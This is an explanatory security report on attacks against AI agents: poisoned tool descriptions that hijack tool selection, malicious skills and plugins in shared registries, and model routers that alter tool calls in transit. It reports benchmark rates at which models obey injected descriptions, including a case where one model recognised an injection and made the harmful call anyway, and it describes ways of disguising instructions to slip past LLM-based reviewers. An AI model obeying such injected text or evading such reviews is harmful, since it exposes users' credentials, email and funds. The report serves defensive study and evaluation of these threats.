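A large tool library has too many descriptions to fit comfortably in a model's context window, so many agents choose a tool in two steps. First, a retriever (a search program) converts the request *q* and each tool's description *d* into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are:

score(*d*) = Sim(*f*(*q*), *g*(*d*))

Here *f* and *g* are the conversions, and Sim measures similarity. The retriever passes the *k* highest-scoring tools to the model, which picks one. A malicious description therefore has to resemble the request closely enough to put its tool in the top *k*, and then cause the model to pick that tool.

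*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an automated attack on both steps. The attacker can't see the library, the retriever or the model, so they practise on a substitute system. The researchers added a single malicious entry to a library of either 199 or 9,650 tools. For each library, they chose seven tasks, phrased each in 100 ways, and set *k* to 5.

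GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time in the small library and 85.1% in the large one. Choosing at random from a shortlist of five would select it 20% of the time. Without the attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool at least 98% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant of the eight models overall, but it still chose the malicious tool 70% to 83% of the time.

Hand-written commands to pick a tool did much worse, with success rates of at most 32%, because the retriever rarely shortlisted tools whose descriptions contained them. A retriever gives some unintended protection against crude attacks. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents probably have different success rates.

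Ordinary advertising can have a similar effect. In one of Li, Cui and colleagues' tests, a malicious search tool was advertised as optimised for quick answers, and a Qwen model chose it over Google Search for all 30 queries. Added praise worked less well against rival tools whose descriptions already included appealing claims. This gives honest developers a reason to add such claims too, which would make descriptions less useful to everyone.

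### Whether better models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or skip that step, only partly support this:

| Qwen3 model size (parameters) | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
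|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one.

Li, Cui and colleagues also found that weaker models were harder to exploit. Helpers that ran first succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o but only 25.9% with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Llama appeared safer in large part because it often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs. The researchers had also developed the helpers with GPT-4o, which favours attacks on that model in the comparison.

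Newer results contradict the general claim. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 setups, made up of the 11 frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They gave each agent a trusted server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret, then ran 45 attack scenarios. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run and recorded any contact with a simulated attacker's address. The table shows ten of the models.

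| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much safer than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developer's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. That seems plausible, although the attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones.

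DeepSeek-R1's low rate is suspicious because attacks on the same model succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox, the second-highest rate of any model tested there. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether models could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that struggled to use the tools would look resistant. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also identical across nine of the setups, which would be surprising if the model were using the tools and sometimes resisting.

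The overall success rate of 22.9% included attacks that only partly succeeded. The simulated attacker's address received the secret in 255 runs, or about 3% of those with a valid result. Real losses could be higher, because in another 1,067 runs the agent called the malicious server's tool, which only pretended to send data. A real attacker's server would have received whatever the agent put in those calls.

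In 4 of the 10 runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

*ToolHazard* (2026), another benchmark with mixed results, placed attacks in an agent's environment, though not necessarily in tool descriptions. The success rate of attacks on tool selection fell from 75.6% for GPT-4.1 to 59.1% for GPT-5, and from 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a different style of attack succeeded more often against the newer model in each pair, with the rate for Gemini rising from 32.7% to 63.2%.

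Developers report strong results for the latest models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about 18 times fewer successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in how well Mythos 5 and its safeguards block prompt injection, despite a reassuring headline. These figures cover prompt injection in general, so they are only indirect evidence about tool descriptions.

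*SEAL* (2026) notes that most tool-poisoning studies test a single round of work. A real agent may keep a poisoned description in its context for hours and make hundreds of decisions, so an attack with a low success rate per task could still succeed eventually.

### Why approval prompts often fail

Cursor asked the user before it ran the adding tool, but the confirmation window showed only a simplified summary and hid the stolen key, even in its expanded view. Showing every input in full would fix that problem. It would also let a careful user notice a changed email address.

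A harder problem is that the confirmation prompt shows the user an action but not what led to it. Shaikh and Montaruli make this point about Agno, a framework that can require confirmation before a tool runs. The user might see a request to read a file and assume that the task requires it, when the instruction to read it came from the description of an unrelated tool.

Having users approve each tool when they first connect it doesn't help much either. In a shadowing attack, the harmful action goes through a trusted tool the user has already approved. A server can also change a tool's description after approval.

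Helper tools are especially difficult to catch with permission prompts because their requests make sense. A user who wants a flight to Lisbon has no obvious reason to refuse an airport-code lookup. Li, Cui and colleagues also warn that frequent prompts lead to permission fatigue, which is another reason to reserve prompts for serious actions such as payments.

### Showing and scanning descriptions

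Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool description and marking which parts only the model would normally see. This would expose crude attacks like the ones in its demonstrations. Showing the text takes little work, but someone has to read it, and an agent with several servers may have dozens of tools. Reading also won't reveal that a helper tool that looks plausible is malicious.

Software can help review tool descriptions. *MCPSecBench* (2025) distinguishes static protection, which checks a server before use, from dynamic protection, which monitors it during use. Shaikh and Montaruli built a static scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Every detection came from the check for instruction-like wording.

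The scanner missed attacks that arrived outside the description or used less direct wording. Most of its false alarms came from harmless descriptions that referred to another tool, as good documentation often does. Li, Cui and colleagues note that popular, benign tools also contain emphatic orders to use them, which makes malicious descriptions harder to distinguish. At its false-positive rate, a company with 200 harmless tools would have to review about 14. That is manageable, but the scanner would still miss more than half of these attacks.

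Detectors of unnatural text work poorly against fluent attacks. The best one Shi and colleagues tested missed 86% of the malicious tool descriptions from one version of ToolHijacker when set to flag less than 1% of harmless ones.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a different approach, a proposal called TRUSTDESC that replaces the developer's description with one generated from the tool's code. This should remove instructions and boasts unrelated to the tool's function. It requires access to the code, which users often won't have when a tool runs on someone else's server.

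Simpler rules also provide some protection. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, refuses to load two tools with the same name. This rule blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios and helped reduce the attack success rate to 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% in nine of the other setups.

None of the frameworks deliberately defended against poisoned descriptions, and their developers disagree with the researchers about whose job that is. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as it receives it. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted and that an attacker would already have to control one. Microsoft's position is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but it offers little protection to someone who installs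 a stranger's server and has no practical way to check it.

### Keeping tools apart

The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Isolation is meant to prevent that combination, but running each tool in a separate environment isn't enough if one model still reads all the tools' descriptions.

Li, Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with IsolateGPT, a system that separates tools and asks the user before one can access another's data. They asked it to compare taxi fares and added a malicious helper tool that offered to calculate taxes and tips. In all ten attempts, the planning model scheduled the helper to run immediately after the genuine fare tool. Another system, ACE, plans before looking at the available tools, then finds tools to match the plan. It always chose a malicious lookalike over the genuine fare tool.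 These were single examples, so they don't show how often either system would fail.

Four lighter defences were also tested on ten of the tools. Helpers that ran first got the agent to call them 78% of the time without a defence, and between 60% and 77% of the time with one. None of the four reduced the share of attempts in which those helpers collected data. Most existing defences look for suspicious instructions in a tool's output, but a helper's output can look completely normal.

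Stronger isolation would keep untrusted descriptions out of the context window of any model that can take serious actions. A currency converter's description can't directly affect outgoing email if the agent that reads it has no email tool. This isolation is less convenient, since a travel assistant needs to search, pay and send confirmations for one job. A developer could give the fare-search tools to one agent and the payment and email tools to another, and limit their messages to structured fields. The second agent would still have to check the price with the airline before paying.

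## How malicious entries get into shared tool registries

A poisoned description can only mislead an agent that has loaded it, and many agents get their tools from shared registries. These registries list MCP servers, plugins that add functions to an agent, and skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and description that help the agent decide when to read the rest.

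The catalogues are too large for people to check by hand. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, put the number of skills in May 2026 at about 64,000 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and 91,000 on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. An attacker can exploit a weak or missing check at each stage of an entry's life:

| Stage | What an attacker can do | Weak or missing check |
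|---|---|---|
| Publication | Submit a harmful entry or use a misleading name | The registry may not verify the publisher or may miss the harm |
| Ranking | Write text that moves the entry up the search results | Rankings measure relevance and popularity, not safety |
| Installation | Run harmful code as soon as someone installs the tool | The user's software may not confirm what it received |
| Update | Change a tool that users have already approved | The new version may not get the review that the first one did |
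| Removal | Keep using copies that people have already installed | The registry can delist an entry but usually can't uninstall it |

### Names that suggest the wrong publisher

According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers to the official MCP Registry must log in through the code-sharing site GitHub or prove control of a web domain, and can then publish only under a matching name. This prevents a stranger from listing a fare-search tool under an airline's domain, but the stranger can still register a similar domain, and a verified name is not evidence that the tool is safe.

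ClawHub has a comparable rule for plugins. A plugin's name can begin with a scope, a prefix such as `@openclaw/` that identifies the publisher, and only that publisher is supposed to use it. In June 2026, Manifold Security found that ClawHub had not enforced this rule consistently. Of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, 557 had a scope, and 23 of those used the official `@openclaw` or `@clawhub` scope but belonged to unrelated accounts, as Underhill reported in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026). Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub hadn't reserved its official scopes for every package already published.

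HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes* reports that the 23 plugins came from 15 accounts and that 17 of them passed ClawHub's own security scan, including one that presented itself as a security-review tool. All 23 could run code, and some could make payments or export an agent's settings.

Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Some publishers may have used the official scope to show that their plugin worked with OpenClaw. The case is therefore good evidence of a broken check, but not of 23 attacks. Still, any of these publishers could later have released a harmful update under an official-looking name.

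Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June. It also introduced a procedure for disputed names. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, staff can weigh public evidence of ownership and then reserve or transfer a name, or hide or quarantine an entry. This helps an organisation that notices someone using its name. An automatic check at publication is better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing, and it puts very little burden on honest publishers.

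### Review before listing

Registries differ more in how they examine what a publisher submits:

| Registry | Check on the publisher's name | Check on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Must match a verified GitHub account or domain | None of its own |
| ClawHub | A plugin's scope must match its owner | Several automated scans |
| npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages | Only authorised members can use an organisation's scope | Automated scans |

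The official MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package libraries such as npm, which host the software, and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of them, but deliberately keep servers with security vulnerabilities.

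In early 2026, ClawHub was hit by a wave of malicious skills, and the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. ClawHub then added VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, and ClawScan, which uses a language model to review skills. It added an NVIDIA scanner in June.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data, and a third avoided analysis because of its size. A fourth inserted the publisher's referral links into financial advice, and the fifth got agents to pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that benefited its operator. These cases show that harmful skills could pass the scans, but not how often they did.

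Saha and colleagues provide better evidence of how often such scans fail. They collected 100 popular ClawHub skills, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts, and built a local copy of ClawHub's review process, which combined fixed rules, a language-model reviewer and VirusTotal. They selected the 47 skills that were in English and passed every scan, and used GPT-5 to write two harmful instructions for each. This produced 94 malicious skills that differed from the originals only in the text of SKILL.md.

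When the harmful instruction was direct, the process flagged every skill, classifying 68.2% as malicious and the rest as suspicious. ClawHub's policy at the time was to block malicious skills and leave suspicious ones available with a warning, so about 32% would have stayed in the registry.

The researchers also tried four ways of disguising the instructions. Text that tried to persuade the reviewer avoided a blocking verdict in 36.5% of cases. Rewording or reorganising the instruction avoided one in 66.3% to 73.9% of cases, and the rate reached 100% when the reviewer read only part of a long file. The researchers tested a copy of ClawHub's process, so its current scans could do better or worse.

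Reading the whole file would fix the worst of these failures but take some extra computing. Blocking every suspicious skill would be harder on honest publishers. More than half of the 100 popular skills failed the researchers' standard, which required them to be in English and pass every scan. It is unclear how many failed only because of their language, but a strict policy could remove many useful skills.

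### Ranking and selection

An entry that passes review still needs to attract users. Saha and colleagues tested whether text alone could help, again changing only SKILL.md. For each file, they used an automated search to find about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the file's length, that would make the file more similar to a target query such as "travel". The search needed only the scores that the ranking system returned.

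With an OpenAI model measuring similarity, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time. Competing against the 20 popular skills from its category, it ranked in the top three 56% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time. A skill placed at random among about 20 would rank in the top three roughly 15% of the time and in the top ten about half the time.

The attack was much less effective when the researchers tuned the text on one similarity model and tested it on another. In the version that used only ranking scores, the altered skills reached the top ten about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. An attacker therefore seems to need feedback from the registry's own ranking system or one very like it. A registry could probably make this harder by limiting each account's queries and hiding exact scores.

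Saha and colleagues also tested a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which takes popularity into account:

score = word match + similarity in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm makes each additional download count for less, so an established tool has a smaller advantage than its download count suggests. The first 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, add as much to the score as roughly the next 336,000. Altered skills with 579 downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Against the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch, but only 40% after an hour of tracked downloads.

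The last test examined how agents choose between search results. An agent saw an original skill and a copy that did the same thing but had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to use the skill, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. Across 2,000 trials with each of four models, including GPT-5, the agents chose the copy 77.6% of the time.

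A little extra wording was enough to get a skill chosen, as with agent cards and tool descriptions. This matters mainly because an attacker's copy might not do the same thing as the original. Saha and colleagues tested ranking, selection and review separately, so their success rates don't measure how often one malicious skill would get through all three.

### What happens at installation

The official MCP Registry stores information about servers, not the software itself. An entry may point to a package on npm, for example, which the user's software then downloads. To prevent publishers from claiming other people's packages, the registry requires a package to contain the same server name as the entry, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*.

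A flaw reported in May 2026 let some entries for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, skip this check. *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, says the registry accepted an entry without checking the image if the site hosting it was limiting requests. A publisher could then link their own entry to an image they didn't control. Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity, which seems reasonable because it didn't let publishers alter the image or use someone else's name.

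Installing a malicious package can cause harm even if no agent ever uses the tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package called mcp-server-postgres, which imitated the name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database but left out its scope. The package automatically ran code during installation and sent out information about the user's computer.

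### How postmark-mcp turned malicious

The best-known harmful update hit users of postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email. Postmark, an email-delivery company, had published an MCP server under that name on GitHub. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had not published it on npm, so the name was available there. The attack took less than two weeks in September 2025:

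1. **15 September:** Someone unconnected with Postmark uploaded a copy of its server to npm. This publisher maintained 31 other packages, according to the news site The Hacker News (2025).
2. **15–17 September:** The publisher released a rapid series of updates. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, counted 15 harmless versions.
3. **17 September:** Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email. Version 1.0.18 appeared the same day.
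4. **By 25 September:** The package was gone from npm. Koi had asked the publisher for an explanation, and the publisher deleted the package without replying.
5. **26 September:** The public record OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) identified 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

This package was harmless for only about two days, according to dates published by the security company Snyk. Koi presents the case as a warning that a tool can work properly for months before its publisher betrays its users, which is possible but isn't what happened here. Fifteen versions look like a long record of reliable service, but a user who checked the dates would have seen that the record was short.

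The agent had little chance of noticing the theft. It asked the tool to email the right person, and the tool did so and reported success. The package's code added the blind copy after the agent made its request. Screening the tool's description for harmful instructions wouldn't have helped, because the malicious instruction was in the code.

The number of victims is unknown, and neither Koi nor Postmark gives a confirmed count. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, but that includes the harmless versions and may include repeated downloads and copies that nobody used. Koi made an estimate that it calls guesswork. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 affected organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

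### Cloned skills that turned harmful later

In July 2026, an attacker used a similar approach on skills.sh with copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from the research team of a security company, reconstructs the campaign:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, and copies its code |
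| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still unchanged |
| 6 July | The attacker adds harmful code elsewhere in the copied project |
| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful setup instructions to the skills |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills on the registry's list of trending entries |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

The instructions led agents to download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords, login keys and other credentials. They were in a separate setup document, where an agent found them when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, so a reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed the instructions.

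Checking publishers' names as the official MCP Registry does wouldn't have stopped this campaign, because the attacker owned the lookalike organisation. Comparing new skills with existing ones might have stopped it, because the malicious skills were exact copies when they first appeared. A registry could hold exact copies from new accounts for review, but that would delay some honest developers, since people often copy and adapt open-source projects.

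The same attacker also put two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills remained available for about three weeks. This suggests that skills got much less scrutiny than ordinary packages.

On 11 July, the day the skills turned malicious, six of them had a combined 46,600 recorded installs. By 2 August, the total for the whole family had passed 1.7 million. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. It reached the total by adding up the counters of several related skills, and Vercel counts installs rather than people. Some installs happened before the skills became harmful, and later ones did damage only if an agent followed the setup instructions or ran the altered software.

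One copied skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker set up the project. Some of these may have been automated. The install counts helped the skills appear on the trending list, where they probably looked more trustworthy than they were.

The campaign may have been part of a wider problem. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, as well as hundreds of empty package names apparently reserved for later attacks.

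### Hijacked accounts and lapsed domains

An attacker can exploit an established publisher's reputation instead of building one. In November 2025, a self-spreading program infected many npm packages, including the genuine MCP server of Postman, a developer-tools company unrelated to Postmark. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), the infected package stole tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Checking the package's name and publisher wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both were genuine.

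A skill's registry entry often points to files in a GitHub repository, so anyone who takes over the repository can change the skill without touching the registry. AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, describes the hijacking of 925 skills by this route in its September 2026 post *Plugin4Shell*. AIR says this affected 134,000 agents, but that number appears to measure exposure rather than confirmed thefts.

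Expired domains create a similar risk. If a travel company lets its domain expire, someone else can register it and receive requests from every agent that still uses the old address. The new owner could probably also pass a registry check that relies on control of the domain.

OX Security, which sells security products, looked for such domains in a survey of 15,465 public MCP servers. Its research lead described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The servers came from five registries and used 5,095 different hostnames, the names that lead to particular machines on the internet:

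| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Lead to a machine outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer lead to any machine | 2.3% | 117 |
| Run through services that people use to share a personal computer | 0.45% | 23 |
| Use an expired domain that anyone could buy | 0.1% | 6 |

The six expired domains are the clearest danger, since each would cost an attacker only $4 to $12 a year, but they are rare. A foreign location may break a company's rules about where its data can go, but it isn't evidence of malice. OX measured ways servers could be unsafe and did not count how many had attacked anyone.

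The official MCP registry verifies publishers' names, so OX's claim that MCP marketplaces have no vetting is too sweeping, but OX is right that this check isn't a security review. OX also points out that reviewing public code is of limited use for a server that runs on the publisher's own machines, because the publisher can run different code there.

Registries could reduce the domain problem by regularly checking that each domain still works and still belongs to the same publisher, and suspending entries that fail. To guard against hijacked accounts, a registry could require a second person to approve each update to a widely used tool before releasing it. This would slow urgent security fixes and be difficult for developers who work alone.

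### Pinning a tool to a fixed version

Users can avoid harmful updates by pinning a tool, which means setting their software to install one exact version and ignore newer ones. The pin often includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the files that changes if anyone alters them. A user who had reviewed and pinned postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would not have received the version that stole email.

Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone reviews and approves them. A company with 50 tools may need to review fixes every few days. It takes less work to wait two weeks before accepting any new version, in the hope that somebody else finds the problem first. That would have worked for postmark-mcp, which was gone from npm ten days after its first release, but not for the cloned Paperclip skills, which were harmful for three weeks.

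Skills are harder to pin than ordinary packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1,434,046 skills and found that only 20.12% stated a version. It also found different skills with identical or similar names, so a name alone may not identify the right one. A user can pin a skill by the hash of its files, but over 30% of the skills depended on other packages, skills or services, which the hash may not cover.

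Some of these dependencies become known only when the agent is running. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an agent may open a skill's extra files only when it needs them, and that the skill's scripts may find their own dependencies. The referral-link skill that Unit 42 found, for example, downloaded a list of products from the publisher's website every time someone used it. The publisher could change the advice at any time without changing the skill, so pinning the skill would have made no difference.

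Pinning a plugin to a specific version also works only if the software enforces the pin. AIR found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't confirm that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. AIR concludes that a marketplace can't fully fix this flaw, which it calls Plugin4Shell, because the agent has to check the version.

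For one type of package, the official MCP Registry requires the publisher to provide a hash of the file but doesn't check it. The user's software is supposed to check the hash when it installs the package.

### Recall after discovery

When the official MCP Registry removes a server, it changes the entry's status to "deleted". The information in the entry usually remains available, so marketplaces that have copied it need to notice the change and remove their copies. Model Context Protocol recommends that they keep each server's status up to date, but describes no way to enforce this. A February 2026 change, which appears in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode, also lets publishers mark their own versions as deprecated or deleted and explain why. This helps when an honest publisher discovers a problem, but not when the publisher is the attacker.

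Delisting protects people who haven't installed the tool yet. Koi pointed out that copies of postmark-mcp kept forwarding email after the package disappeared from npm. Vercel and GitHub acted quickly on the Paperclip skills, but users still had to find and delete the copies on their own machines. Zenity Labs warned that the harmful instructions might survive in other projects and catalogues that had copied them.

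Deleting the tool doesn't undo a theft, so anyone who ran the harmful version of a Paperclip skill also needs to replace every password and key the agent could reach. To know whether they are affected, users need a record of which tools they installed and which versions they ran. Many won't have one, especially if an agent installed the skill by itself.

The software that runs an agent could make recalls more effective by regularly checking its installed tools against a list of deleted versions and disabling any match. This would have stopped postmark-mcp soon after its discovery, even for users who never heard the news. But whoever controlled the list could also disable a legitimate tool on every machine that checked the list, so the software should accept only lists signed by the registry and get the user's approval before disabling anything important.

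## Impersonated and dishonest intermediaries

An agent that chooses its tools carefully is still vulnerable if someone changes its instructions or its model's answers in transit. An attacker can do this by impersonating the agent's mediator or another intermediary, or by running a real one dishonestly. An identity check can expose an impostor but not the dishonest operator of a real intermediary.

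### What an agent can check

Suppose the flight and hotel agents in the Lisbon booking get their dates from a mediator, and an impostor sends the hotel agent the wrong arrival date in the mediator's name. The hotel agent can reject the message if its signature doesn't match a key the agent stored earlier, as with agent cards, or it can accept recommendations only from the mediator's verified address.

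A wrong date from the real mediator still passes those checks. The hotel agent could ask the flight agent which date it received, and a mismatch would expose the problem. But if the mediator falsely tells both agents that the traveller wants to arrive a day later, their dates will match and neither agent will notice.

There seems to be no publicly documented attack in which someone impersonated an orchestrator or mediator. The evidence consists of demonstrations, most of which involve other identities. TRUSTFORK, for example, put false labels on subagents, not on the orchestrator.

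The closest real cases are shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer a well-known company's models. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit that found 17 of these services in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints it tested (the addresses that answer requests), 45.83% failed a check of which model they served. But the tests covered only three of the 17 services, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so the failure rate may not apply to the rest.

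### How a router sits between two encrypted connections

Researchers have measured model routers more thoroughly than any other intermediary. A router gives an agent access to models from many providers through one address and one account. Developers use routers to save money, to switch models when one is unavailable, or to reach models that are hard to buy in their region. A request travels like this:

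1. The developer enters the router's address in the agent's settings, in place of the model provider's.
2. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends a request. The router decrypts it and chooses a provider.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection to the provider and sends the request from its own account.
4. The provider's response arrives over the second connection. The router decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the agent.

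Because both connections end at the router, it can see the user's prompts, the files the agent has read, any passwords in them and every tool call in the response. It can also change any of this before passing it on. Stricter certificate checks wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that the agent had reached the router its developer chose.

Routers can also send requests through other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) recounts an example from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the main study of malicious routers. A developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses the router service OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that runs the model. Every party in the chain can read and change the traffic, but the developer knows only about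 the reseller.

Most agents allow this kind of setup. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted either a custom address or the user's own credentials. The survey doesn't show how many people use these options.

### Why the agent can't recognise an altered response

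A model's response to an agent has two parts:

*r* = (*x*, *c*)

Here *x* is the text a person reads, and *c* contains the tool calls and their inputs. The agent's software runs *c* after checking little more than its format. This is reasonable with a direct connection, because nobody else could have changed *c*. A malicious router can keep the tool and format but change one input, such as the account that receives a payment, and the agent has no original to compare with the altered call.

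A signature from the provider would let the agent check where a tool call came from. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain a model's extended reasoning but not its text or tool calls, according to *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, a blog post by the vendor Airia.

Unusual wording is an unreliable sign of tampering, because a router can alter a tool call and have the same model rewrite the surrounding text. Luo and colleagues tried this, and a statistical test that compares samples of a model's output still flagged 54.2% of the altered runs, at a threshold that should flag about 5% of genuine ones. The test is too unreliable for approving individual actions, but this result is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can detect such tampering afterwards.

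They also tested whether ordinary software tests would reveal the tampering. A simulated malicious router added security weaknesses to code from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the APPS programming problems, 62.4% of the solutions passed the public tests, slightly below the 65.4% that passed without an attack. Of the solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the weakness, so in about 62% of all tasks the developer would have received code that passed its tests but was less secure.

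The results on real bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework, are harder to interpret. The code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of 60 cases, compared with 10.5% without an attack. Luo and colleagues present the 69.0% in their introduction as cases in which the public tests still passed, but those tests passed in only 51.7% of cases, so the share of fixes that looked correct but were insecure must be lower than 69.0%.

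### Malicious routers on the open market

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, another Chinese marketplace called Xianyu, and online shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. Crosley describes how they tested each one:

1. They registered an account with the router.
2. They ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, on tasks that involved commands, software installation and file changes.
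3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified them as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

They also let the routers see planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
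|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

A router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The AWS credentials counted as used only if someone later tried them on AWS. In some cases, a router further along the chain could have been responsible, so the routers counted in the table aren't necessarily the culprits.

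The wallet theft was real, but the wallet belonged to the researchers and the loss was under $50. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) mentions "real cryptocurrency theft" without making clear whose wallet it was.

Overall, 9 of the 428 routers (2.1%) injected code. Liu and colleagues sampled only part of the market, so this isn't an estimate for all routers. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The sample excluded company-run and invitation-only routers. Managed services from large cloud companies could have a very different rate.

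The study could also have missed malicious routers in its sample. One of the two routers that hid their behaviour acted normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only certain unsupervised coding sessions. Other routers may have attacked only under conditions that the tests never met.

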